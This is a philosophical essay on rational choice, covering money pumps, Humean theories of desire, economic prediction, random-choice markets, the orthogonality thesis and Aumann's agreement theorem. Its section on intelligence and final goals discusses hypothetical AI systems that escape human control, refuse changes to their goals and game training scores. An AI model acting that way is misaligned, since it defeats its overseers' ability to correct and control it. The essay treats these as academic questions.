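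The economist Amartya Sen gives a more familiar case. A diner at a party would like an apple but won't take the last one in the basket, because that would be rude. If there are two apples, the diner takes one. Adding a second apple changes the choice between an apple and nothing, which looks inconsistent. In a version that Mamou discusses, a polite guest chooses one of two items and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and a small apple over a big one. Nobody would call the diner or the guest irrational, since taking the last apple is different from taking one apple of two.

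Once we allow this, however, it is hard to know where to stop. The person with three umbrellas might say that a red umbrella they have just got back is different from a red umbrella they never gave up. The shopper who bought more of whatever was more expensive might enjoy owning expensive things, so that a £10 hat isn't the same as a £5 hat. Utility functions over whole histories are the extreme case, because every outcome differs from every other. If an agent may treat any two outcomes as different, transitivity excludes no pattern of choices. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

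Gustafsson accepts that someone facing the rearranged offers could say they dislike "the red umbrella minus a penny, when I could have kept it for free" more than the green umbrella. They would then refuse the first offer and avoid the pump. To prevent this, he treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them, and argues that it requires indifference here. His money pump therefore depends on a premise about what it is rational to care about.

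Broome thinks every argument for consistency needs a premise like this, and he considers two forms. Under the first, we count outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Under the second, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality sometimes requires us to be indifferent between them. Broome does not decide whether Maurice is irrational, but under either form some preferences are irrational in themselves.

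Followers of David Hume hold that no single preference can be irrational, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who put no rational limits on preferences at all, from moderate ones, who think some combinations of preferences are irrational. Most economists and decision theorists hold something like the moderate view, but Broome argues that it is unstable. Moderate Humeans can't require anyone to be indifferent between two outcomes, because that would make it irrational to prefer one of them. So they must let an agent distinguish outcomes however he likes, and then consistency no longer constrains what he chooses.

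James Dreier answers on the Humeans' behalf in *Rational preference* (1996). We can ask Maurice whether he really cares about looking cowardly. If he does, he should also have a preference between mountaineering and staying at home when the alternative to home was Rome. He could never face this choice, because in a choice between home and mountaineering the alternative to home is mountaineering, but he can imagine it. If he would prefer home, his other preferences make sense. If he hadn't noticed the circle in his preferences, or doesn't care which alternative he turned down, he is irrational. A Humean can therefore criticise Maurice by the standard of his own preferences, without telling him what to care about.

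Mamou thinks that this test picks out the wrong people. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows that she could have stayed at home. Her feelings concern Rome and not mountaineering, so she may fail Dreier's test even though her choices are just as reasonable. Mamou's own defence of moderate Humeanism is that decision theory starts from a description of the problem that already includes everything the agent cares about. Whether that description is a good one is a separate question that still needs a theory.

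Either reply may save moderate Humeanism as a view about what Maurice ought to prefer, but neither helps an observer much. The observer sees only Maurice's actual choices and has to decide which differences matter to Maurice before calling any of those choices inconsistent. Asking Maurice would help, but his answer would be information about what he wants.

The rule about average posteriors avoids this trouble, because it concerns probabilities and not outcomes.

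### Do capable agents have to maximise utility?

Some AI safety researchers have used consistency to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a prominent example. These researchers usually argue that an agent will sometimes choose a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. They add that a sufficiently capable system would avoid dominated strategies, so it must behave like an expected utility maximiser. They often cite "coherence theorems" for the first claim.

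The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes that step. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to every possible circumstance. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete.

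Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley thinks an agent can have a gap in its preferences, where it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But they may still have no preference after the dollar is added, because a dollar seems irrelevant to such a difficult comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that rationality doesn't require completeness, although most decision theorists want it to be possible to fill the gaps without violating the other requirements of rationality.

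A gap can lead to a loss. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since they have no preference between the items in either trade. But their preferences don't require them to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, an owner who has given up the egg refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley proves that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the policy never requires it to act against a preference. The policy also protects it from every money pump for completeness. Since Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions assume completeness, Thornley concludes that they don't show that advanced systems will satisfy those conditions either.

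The difference would be visible in behaviour. An agent with this gap might choose the egg over the album on Monday, then choose the album over the egg plus a dollar when given a fresh choice on Tuesday. Thornley's agent loses nothing by making both choices, but an expected utility maximiser who always wants more money could not make them both unless its tastes had changed overnight.

Defenders of coherence arguments have answered that the definition he attacks is too narrow. On their looser definition, a coherence theorem is any result showing that an agent must have some kind of consistency to avoid some kind of self-inflicted loss, and several theorems fit that description. This is a fair point about the term, but it doesn't supply the missing argument for completeness. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales also concluded that the argument from exploitation fails, though he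 thinks the way it fails is useful for working out how to model advanced systems.

Even if completeness were a requirement and every capable agent maximised expected utility, an observer would still need to know which outcomes the agent distinguishes, because any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function over whole histories. Some defenders of coherence arguments agree that the theorems are uninteresting when utilities are defined over whole histories. They apply the theorems to agents that care about a limited set of things, such as money or other resources, where giving something up for nothing is a loss.

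## Why do economic models of rational choice predict anything?

Economists assume that people are rational, and many of their predictions come true. For example, shops usually sell fewer umbrellas when they raise the price. Yet Zambrano and Ledyard proved that almost any behaviour is rational for somebody with suitable wants and beliefs, so the predictions must also depend on other premises.

Simon wrote in *Rationality in Psychology and Economics* (1986) that the assumption of utility maximisation supplies "only a small part of the premises in economic reasoning", and often an inessential part. The other premises are auxiliary assumptions about what people want, believe and expect. Simon thought economists needed evidence about which information people use and how they process it to get these assumptions right, and that they had collected very little.

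The economist Kenneth Arrow was more concerned with how much people would have to know. In the most complete theory of competitive markets, there is a price today for every good delivered on any future date and in any circumstance, such as an umbrella delivered next March if March is wet. A buyer who knows all these prices only has to pick the best combination of goods. But most of these markets don't exist, so buyers must predict future prices. In *Rationality of Self and Others in an Economic System*, Arrow (1986) describes the need to predict them as a burden of an entirely different magnitude. Two rational buyers who predict prices by different methods will make different purchases.

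Economists often fill this gap by assuming rational expectations. Blume and Easley consider the name a misuse of "rational", because people can act in what they see as their own best interest and still be mistaken about what that is.

### Why umbrella sales fall

If the price of an umbrella rises from £10 to £12, a rational shopper might take this as a sign that umbrellas will cost £15 next week, and buy two today. To predict a fall in sales, an economist has to assume that shoppers don't expect further increases and that their tastes haven't changed.

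Even then, people don't necessarily buy less of a good when its price rises. A poor household might need ten meals a week, have £18 to spend, and want as much meat as it can afford. If a bread meal costs £1 and a meat meal costs £3, it buys six bread meals and four meat ones. If a bread meal goes up to £1.50, the same meals would cost £21, so the household replaces two of the meat meals with bread, which brings the total back to £18. Economists call bread in this case a Giffen good, meaning one that people buy more of when its price rises.

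If the household also receives £3, so that it can still afford its old meals, rationality does predict that it will buy no more bread than before. Any set of meals that costs £21 at the new prices and includes more than six bread meals would have cost less than £18 at the old prices. The household could therefore have bought those meals before, but it chose others.

To predict that sales will fall when the price rises, the economist must also assume that people buy more of a good when they have more money. This is probably true of umbrellas, but it is a fact about people's tastes and doesn't follow from their rationality. The economist also can't tell from the premise of rationality whether sales will fall by 1 per cent or by half.

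Simon (1985), in *Human Nature in Politics*, examines how two theories predict that economies go through booms and slumps. In John Maynard Keynes's theory, workers mistake a change in their money wages for a change in what those wages will buy. In Robert Lucas's, businesspeople mistake general inflation for a rise in the price of their own product. Both theories are otherwise fairly orthodox, and in both, the mistake produces the cycle.

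Simon was equally critical of his own work. In 1951 he had used a theorem and fifteen numbered equations to explain why firms hire employees instead of buying each piece of work separately. In *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, Simon (1978) reduces the argument to a few sentences. A worker who doesn't much mind which task they do will let an employer choose for a small inducement. The employer will pay it because it benefits from postponing the choice until it knows what needs doing. The explanation depends on what the worker wants and what the employer doesn't yet know, and it requires only that both be sensible.

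### Adding people together

Economists mostly make predictions about markets, where they add up many people's choices. Rationality restricts the total even less than it restricts each person's choices.

Excess demand is the amount of a good that people want at given prices, minus the amount available. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied what individual rationality implies about it. Quah explains that if people's preferences are continuous and they would always like a little more of something, total excess demand has no sudden jumps as prices change. It also obeys Walras' law, meaning that the value of excess demand, added up over all goods, is zero, because people spend exactly what they have. Little else follows, because for almost any pattern of excess demand that meets these two conditions and stays the same when all prices double, there is some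 group of rational people who would produce it.

Economists had asked which patterns of demand a single rational consumer could have. *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012) presents the theorems as extending that question to a whole market. A single rational consumer has to pass the revealed preference test from the previous section. The shopper who failed it bought one umbrella and two hats when umbrellas were £5 and hats were £10, then two umbrellas and one hat when the prices swapped. A group of consumers can fail the test even if each of them is rational.

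Now suppose these are the combined purchases of two people. A hatter wants only hats, and an umbrella maker wants only umbrellas. Each sells three items a week and pays £10 in rent. When hats cost £10 and umbrellas cost £5, the hatter has £20 left and buys two hats, while the umbrella maker has £5 left and buys one umbrella. When the prices swap, so do their incomes, and they buy one hat and two umbrellas. Each person is consistent, but their combined purchases look inconsistent because the change in prices also changed how much each person had to spend.

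Total demand for a good can therefore rise with its price, and a market may have several prices at which supply equals demand. One remedy is to assume that everyone has the same tastes and spends the same share of their income on each good, however rich they are. The market then behaves like a single shopper with everyone's combined income. But this is another auxiliary assumption, and a doubtful one, since poor households spend a larger share of their income on food than rich ones do.

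### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that demand can fall when price rises even if nobody is rational. Imagine shoppers who each have £100 and spend it all, dividing it at random between umbrellas and other goods. If umbrellas cost £1, a shopper is equally likely to buy any number from 0 to 100, so the average is 50. If the price doubles to £2, the most anyone can buy is 50, and the average falls to 25. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker’s Irrational Consumer*, describes shoppers who choose at random from everything they can afford, including combinations that leave money unspent. For them, the same price rise lowers the average from about 33 to about 17.

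One random shopper has a one in four chance of buying more umbrellas after the price rise. In a crowd of a thousand, the random differences between shoppers almost entirely cancel out.

Random shoppers also buy fewer umbrellas when they are compensated for the price rise. An extra £50 would let them afford their old average of 50 umbrellas and £50 of other goods, but they now buy only 37.5 umbrellas on average. Bread was a Giffen good for the rational household, which bought more of it when the price rose, but random shoppers never do this on average. In this respect they are easier to predict than rational shoppers. The blog Fresh Economic Thinking quotes Becker's conclusion that the main evidence that households behave as if they were rational supports the opposite claim equally well.

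A fall in sales after a price rise doesn't show whether shoppers choose randomly or consistently. The two kinds of shopper differ in how consistent their choices are. If random shoppers have £25 in each of the two weeks with umbrellas and hats, and can buy fractions of each, one in nine will fail the revealed preference test. With more weeks and more price changes, more of them will fail, while consistent shoppers who prefer more to less will always pass. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that use Becker's random shopper as the alternative to rational choice.

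### Traders who bid at random

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder applied Becker's idea to a trading market. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes a version in which six buyers and six sellers were all copies of a one-line computer program. Each buyer had a value for every unit it might buy, and each seller had a cost for every unit it might sell. Buyers bid a random amount between zero and their value, and sellers asked for a random amount between their cost and $200. The traders had no memory and didn't learn. The market was a double auction, in which the highest bid and the lowest ask have priority, and a trade took place whenever a bid met an ask.

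In 1993, Gode and Sunder compared random traders who were not allowed to make a loss with random traders who were, and with people. They measured efficiency as the percentage of the largest possible total gains that the traders achieved. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the results for five markets with different values and costs.

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
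|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Random, no losses | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| People | 99.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.2% |

The ban on losses doesn't guarantee an efficient market. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example in which buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers' costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Matching the three highest values with the three lowest costs produces a total gain of 15. Matching each value with the cost just below it lets all five units trade without a loss, but the total gain is only 5.

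The auction's rules make such bad matches less likely. A buyer with a low value can displace one with a high value only by bidding more, and can't bid above its own value. The further apart the two values are, the more displacement wastes, but the less often it happens. In a simple model where all the bids and asks arrive before each trade, Sunder reports a minimum expected efficiency of 81 per cent.

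Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency came mainly from the market's rules and that traders didn't need to seek profit. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Gode and Sunder had called the ban on losses a budget constraint, but a real budget constraint only stops people from spending money they don't have. A shop can turn away a customer who has £15 and wants an £18 umbrella. But if the customer has £50 and the umbrella is worth only £15 to them, the shop can't know this and has no reason to refuse the sale, so only the customer can avoid the loss. Gjerstad and Shachat therefore count the ban as a form of rationality. They also found that the random traders' prices never settled down, with a median standard deviation within a trading period of 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people.

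Tubaro agrees that the ban on losses describes the traders' behaviour, but points out that it requires much less than maximisation, since they accept any gain, however small. This seems the right reading of the table, where traders who merely avoid losses get nearly all the possible gains and those who don't can miss half. But the no-loss traders still have wants, because the programmers gave each of them a value or a cost, and the ban makes no sense without one.

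### What the premise of rationality adds

Blume and Easley defend economists' use of rationality even if random choice explains so much. Writing in 2007, they argued that economists want to explain markets by people's motives, and that there were no serious alternatives. Models in which people have goals but don't optimise had each worked only for a small class of problems.

Shoppers who choose at random respond only to changes in what they can afford. If forecasters predict a wet week while prices and incomes stay the same, these shoppers buy as many umbrellas as before, but rational shoppers who dislike getting wet buy more.

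Agent A shows how the premise connects one assumption to several predictions. A assigns a disutility of 10 to getting soaked and 2 to carrying the umbrella, so A should carry it when the chance of rain exceeds 0.2. At present, A carries it only after a "wet" forecast, and an observer who knew only this habit would expect it to continue. But if the forecaster gets worse, so that it rains after a quarter of "dry" forecasts, and A knows this, A should start carrying the umbrella every day. A should also do so if the forecasts stay the same but a lighter umbrella reduces the disutility of carrying it to 0.5, because the threshold is then only 0.05.

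This also partly answers Simon's complaint about how economists explain insurance. They see that some people buy it and others don't, and attribute the difference to risk aversion. That explains nothing if they infer people's risk aversion only from whether they buy insurance. But if they also use it to predict how the same people will invest their savings, the assumption can turn out to be wrong.

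### Agents with unfamiliar goals

We can make some of these predictions without knowing anyone's goals. If the price of umbrellas rises to £2, a shopper with £100 can buy at most 50, whether the shopper is a person or a computer program. Anyone who was buying more than 50 has to buy fewer, but someone who was buying 30 may go on buying 30 or switch to 40.

The fall in the average is less certain, because it depends on Becker's assumption that purchases are spread evenly along the budget line. Some spread is plausible among people because their tastes vary. But a thousand copies of one program with the same goal might all buy exactly 30 umbrellas at either price, and their choices would not average out as a crowd's do.

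The prediction about compensated shoppers holds for any consistent agent that cares only about the goods it buys and prefers more to less. It can fail for an agent that enjoys paying high prices. To predict that a trader will refuse a loss, an observer must also know what the trader would count as a loss. A buyer who pays £18 for a £15 umbrella may be trying to push up the price of the hundred umbrellas in its warehouse. Keynes's and Lucas's predictions would be the least likely to hold for other kinds of agent, because they depend on particular mistakes that human workers and businesspeople make about money.

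## Does rationality settle what to want or what to believe?

Economists can predict a good deal once they add premises about what people want and believe, but they have to get those premises by asking people, guessing or studying past behaviour. The premises might instead follow from rationality itself. Suppose rationality required everyone to dislike getting wet equally, and permitted only one probability of rain on any given evidence. An observer who had seen the evidence could then work out whether a rational person would take an umbrella. Hardly anyone believes this much, but some philosophers think rationality requires certain ends, and others think it never permits more than one response to the same evidence.

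### Hume on what reason can do

Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason only traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers what causes what, and that neither moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account only because he wants something, such as to pay a debt. Similarly, a "wet" forecast makes A pick up the umbrella only because A already dislikes getting soaked.

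Hume also argues that a desire can't conflict with reason because, unlike a belief, it doesn't describe anything and so can't be false. Thirst and anger can no more be false than being over five feet tall can. He accepts calling a desire unreasonable only when it depends on a false belief about what exists or when the person picks means that won't achieve the end, and in both cases he blames the belief. Someone who wants a fruit because they expect it to be delicious will stop wanting it when they learn that it isn't. Once the beliefs are correct, it isn't contrary to reason even for a man to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort.

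Hume's claim that reason alone cannot oppose a desire seems to conflict with the common experience of reason holding a desire back. Hume replies that some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are calm, and usually produce so little feeling that people mistake them for reasoning. On his view, someone who prudently restrains their anger is acting on another desire.

If Hume is right, A can learn how likely rain is and what a soaking feels like, but no argument can show that A's 10, rather than B's 2.5, is the correct amount to mind getting soaked.

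### Could reason require certain ends?

Christine Korsgaard, who follows Immanuel Kant, argues that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing humanity. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and their answer depends on how they see themselves. Being a psychiatrist, for example, gives someone a reason to keep patients' secrets, and being a parent, citizen or believer gives other reasons. These identities vary, and people can give most of them up, but they always need some identity that provides reasons because they are human beings, who reflect on what they do. Korsgaard concludes that someone who treats any identity as a source of reasons must treat their own humanity as one too. She uses a further argument to extend this to the humanity of everyone else.

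*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) reports Allan Gibbard's reply that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering in the world as possible. He might value his own power to reflect and choose but care nothing for that of his victims, so the argument Gibbard was answering depends heavily on the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's.

Even if that step were sound, it would help an observer little. Korsgaard distinguishes the authority of reflection from its power, because people often fail to do what they conclude they should, and then feel guilt or regret. Her argument is about what reflective agents ought to value, which may not be what they do value. It also leaves most choices open, since A and B can both respect humanity and still disagree about umbrellas.

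In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith made the bolder claim that everyone who reasoned perfectly would have the same basic desires. This had to hold for every possible reasoner, so it was not enough for people to all happen to want, say, pleasure. Smith thought argument would gradually bring people's moral beliefs together, and that their desires would follow because coherent people who come to believe something is desirable also come to desire it. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, objected that Smith had not adequately justified his prediction that desires would converge, or his claim that there can be reasons for action only if they do.

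In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now agrees that his argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names resemble Peter Singer's and T. M. Scanlon's. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds to reject them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, and Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who wants people to live by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Smith could not say which of them reasoned badly without already knowing what is desirable, which the convergence of good reasoners was supposed to establish.

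Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. Agents form beliefs and act on them to satisfy their desires, and they can do this well or badly, just as a parasite can live off its host well or badly. Smith thinks that this standard, together with some basic facts about the world, gives all reflective agents the same moral obligations. But his ranking of agents runs from ideal ones down to magpies, sharks and perhaps some insects. An observer who learns only that something is an agent doesn't know where it ranks, and most agents are far below the ideal.

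### Pain on a future Tuesday

Derek Parfit attacked Hume's view with an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, though when Tuesday arrives, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs, and he accepts that he is the person who will suffer, so on Hume's view he is not irrational. Parfit thinks he is, because the fact that a day is a Tuesday is no reason to care less about pain. If Parfit is right, a preference can be irrational in itself, and Broome thought any useful consistency requirement has to assume this.

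The same man would behave oddly with his umbrella. On Monday he would lend it out for all of Tuesday in return for a penny, but on Tuesday morning, with dark clouds overhead, he would pay much more to get it back.

In 2009 Sharon Street defended future-Tuesday indifference by asking in detail what a person who had it would be like. Petersen retells her story of Hortense, who books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that she will be horrified on the day and will cancel, so she hires thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will remember the plan and try to escape. Hortense seems more like two people fighting over a body than one person with a strange preference. She might also decide that the fight isn't worth it and pay for the anaesthetic, and then she would behave like everyone else.

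In Street's other version, the man's attitude never changes. A strange evolutionary history lets him feel pain every Tuesday without minding it, like a monk who has trained himself in detachment. Street finds him eccentric but perfectly coherent, and sees no reason to call him irrational.

Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), replies that this is no longer Parfit's case. If someone locked the calm man in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. His preference therefore depends on his distress, not on the date. To test for indifference to the date itself, Chappell gives him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday, when he will be brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he chooses the Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on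 Tuesdays, but if he chooses the Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

Chappell's test isolates the preference Parfit had in mind, and that preference is hard to defend. But a rule against it would exclude very little, since A and B both pass the test, as does anyone whose concerns don't depend on arbitrary dates. Everyone in the dispute agrees that the man could exist, and an observer who assumed he didn't would make bad predictions about his behaviour on Mondays.

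### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, or about making paperclips. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

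Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to include more than these skills. Parfit may be right that a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, but that man could still be a superb planner. There may also be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, but a machine might be excellent at planning and still lack the ability to understand them. Bostrom's thesis is therefore compatible with most of what Korsgaard, Smith and Parfit say. Hume's theory supports it, but the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong.

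Petersen argues, partly as devil's advocate, that highly intelligent machines might become ethical without anyone arranging it. Programmers can't write down a complicated goal in full. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips that nobody is left to use. The machine would have to learn these details, which raises a problem Petersen traces to Hume. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing.

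Petersen's solution is to have the machine seek coherence among all its beliefs and possible goals. This coherence must extend over time, since an agent like Hortense, who plots against her own future self, hardly counts as one agent. Because a program can copy and alter itself, a machine has no sharp line between its future self and a descendant, or between its past self and the people who designed it. In seeking a coherent goal, it should therefore take account of its designers' purposes, and then of other people's, because the lines between people's goals are blurred too. Petersen thinks that reconciling everyone's goals in this way is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

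Petersen gives this outcome a probability of about 30 per cent, and says that the argument doesn't cover a machine whose simple goal programmers can specify exactly, such as making clips of a certain alloy, shape and size. A more serious weakness is that coherence doesn't determine whose goals have to fit together. A spy can learn what an enemy wants without coming to want it. Petersen's machine would need some reason to treat other people's purposes as part of its own, and blurred boundaries alone don't seem to provide one.

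Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis but object to its use in arguments that AI could wipe out humanity. These arguments combine the thesis with the premise that AI will surpass humans in general intelligence and escape their control. Müller and Cannon think the two premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task, as when an adult lets a young child win at chess because there is more to the game than winning. The orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at achieving a goal that somebody has supplied. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but can never think that some things matter more than Go. They see no good reason why it should be able to have the first thought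 but not the second.

Dung answers in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a machine can have such thoughts without acting on them. A machine that wanted only paperclips might write excellent papers on ethics. But it would judge any change to its goal by its present goal, and it would probably make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. This seems a good reply to Müller and Cannon, since it explains why a machine might see a reason to rob the bank but ignore reasons to stop.

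People sometimes revise their deepest aims, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. One suggestion is that our real final goals are biological drives such as hunger, which we never revise, although hunger strikers put other ends first. Dung's other suggestion, which is more convincing, is that engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns to maximise a score its designers chose. The designers can pick almost any score, and some game-playing systems have become very good at going round in circles to collect points that nobody intended them to get.

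Dung also considers an objection from Olle Häggström. Suppose there are objective moral truths, a superintelligent machine would know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Then the machine would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent towards the link with motivation. But Dung reads that link as a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, believers in the link will conclude that its judgement wasn't sincere, but the link won't have prevented the killing.

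### What is possible and what is likely

These arguments mostly concern what an intelligent agent could want, not what it probably would want. A pack of cards can be in any order, for example, but a new one is nearly always sorted by suit. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, then reason as if they probably will, and so exaggerate the chance of a hostile AI.

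The two claims need different evidence. Bostrom's examples support the first, though he notes that a possible goal isn't necessarily easy to give to a machine. To assess the second, we need to know how the agent came to have its goals. In a paper that Dung discusses, Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a capable system would usually develop both, though it would still be possible to have one without the other. However, some systems pursue badly chosen scores very competently, which is evidence that skill doesn't bring good aims with it. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use just any score to train a system for the full range of difficult real-world tasks.

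Bostrom also mentions evidence about a machine's goals that doesn't depend on what reason requires. If we know the designers are competent, we can expect the machine to pursue the goal they chose. If engineers copied a human brain in detail, we could expect the copy to start with roughly human motives. Both are facts about a particular agent's history, like knowing that A grew up somewhere cold and hates getting wet.

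### Does evidence permit only one attitude?

Hume's argument that desires can't be false doesn't apply to beliefs, so reason may constrain beliefs more than desires. The uniqueness thesis holds that a body of evidence permits at most one rational attitude to any proposition, whether that is belief, disbelief, suspended judgement or an exact probability. Permissivists deny the thesis and often cite juries, whose members hear the same evidence and can apparently disagree without anyone being irrational. Defenders of the thesis reply that jurors never share all their evidence, because each also has a lifetime of different experience.

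Roger White defended uniqueness in 2005 with the example of a pill. If the evidence in a trial made it equally rational to believe the defendant guilty and to believe the defendant innocent, a juror could study it for weeks and reach one of these beliefs, or swallow a pill that produces one at random. It would then be hard to say why studying the evidence is better than taking the pill. Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that a juror has standards for weighing evidence and thinks they are reliable. The juror will therefore think study much more likely than the pill to lead to the truth, even if someone with other standards is rational too.

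Defenders of uniqueness have to say what the one permitted attitude is. An old suggestion is that a person with no relevant evidence should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Someone who has just arrived in an unknown country might divide the possibilities into rain and no rain, and put the chance of rain at 1/2, or divide them into rain, cloud and clear sky, and put it at 1/3. If their threshold for carrying an umbrella is a 0.4 chance of rain, they should carry one under the first division but not under the second.

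In 1952 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a family of rules for learning from experience. If each day is either wet or dry, and *w* of *n* observed days were wet, a typical rule puts the chance of rain tomorrow at (*w* + λ/2) ÷ (*n* + λ). Everybody who uses it starts at 1/2, and a larger λ means slower learning. After 30 wet days in 98, someone with a λ of 2 puts the chance of rain at 31 ÷ 100, or 0.31. Someone with a λ of 100 puts it at 80 ÷ 198, or about 0.404. If both carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 0.4, the first leaves it at home and the second takes it. Both have coherent priors and update correctly on the same evidence. A defender of uniqueness must say that at least one of them has the wrong λ, and nobody has found a generally accepted way to show which.

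### Aumann's agreement theorem

Disagreement seems harder to justify once people know about it. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have quite different information.

Suppose there are four equally likely weather patterns, and it rains in patterns 1 and 4, so the event of rain is {1, 4}. Ruth's barometer shows whether the pattern is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Sam's shows whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. How both barometers work is common knowledge between them. Today's pattern is 1. Ruth knows that it is 1 or 2, so she puts the chance of rain at 1/2. Sam knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he puts it at 1/3. They take turns announcing their probabilities, and the table shows what each would announce under each pattern.

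| Announcement | Pattern 1 or 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sam's first | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Ruth's second | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sam's second | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Sam learns nothing from Ruth's first announcement, since she would say 1/2 whatever the pattern. Sam's answer of 1/3 lets Ruth rule out pattern 4. If the pattern were 3, she would now know it and drop to 0. She repeats 1/2, so Sam rules out pattern 3, which leaves patterns 1 and 2, and he moves to 1/2. If Ruth and Sam both have a threshold of 0.4 for taking an umbrella, Sam was going to leave his at home and now takes it.

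Each of them knew the other's first figure before either spoke. Sam knew Ruth would say 1/2 in any case, and Ruth knew Sam would say 1/3 in both patterns she considered possible. But Sam couldn't rule out pattern 3, and in pattern 3 Ruth would not have known whether his figure was 1/3 or 1. So the figures were not common knowledge, and the theorem didn't yet apply.

When the posteriors are common knowledge, both people know that the true pattern lies in a certain set, and each person's information divides that set into parts. Ruth's posterior must be the same in every part of her division, so averaging over the parts shows that it equals the probability of rain over the whole set. The same is true of Sam's posterior. Since Ruth and Sam have the same prior, they assign the whole set the same probability of rain, so their posteriors are equal. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved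 in 1982 that exchanges like Ruth and Sam's always end in agreement after finitely many steps if each person's information divides the possibilities into finitely many parts.

Their agreement depends on the common prior. Suppose Sam had started by giving pattern 2 a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6, and Ruth knew this. His probability would begin at 1/5 and rise to 1/4 after Ruth's second announcement, while Ruth's would still be 1/2. They would then have the same information and know each other's probabilities, but continue to disagree.

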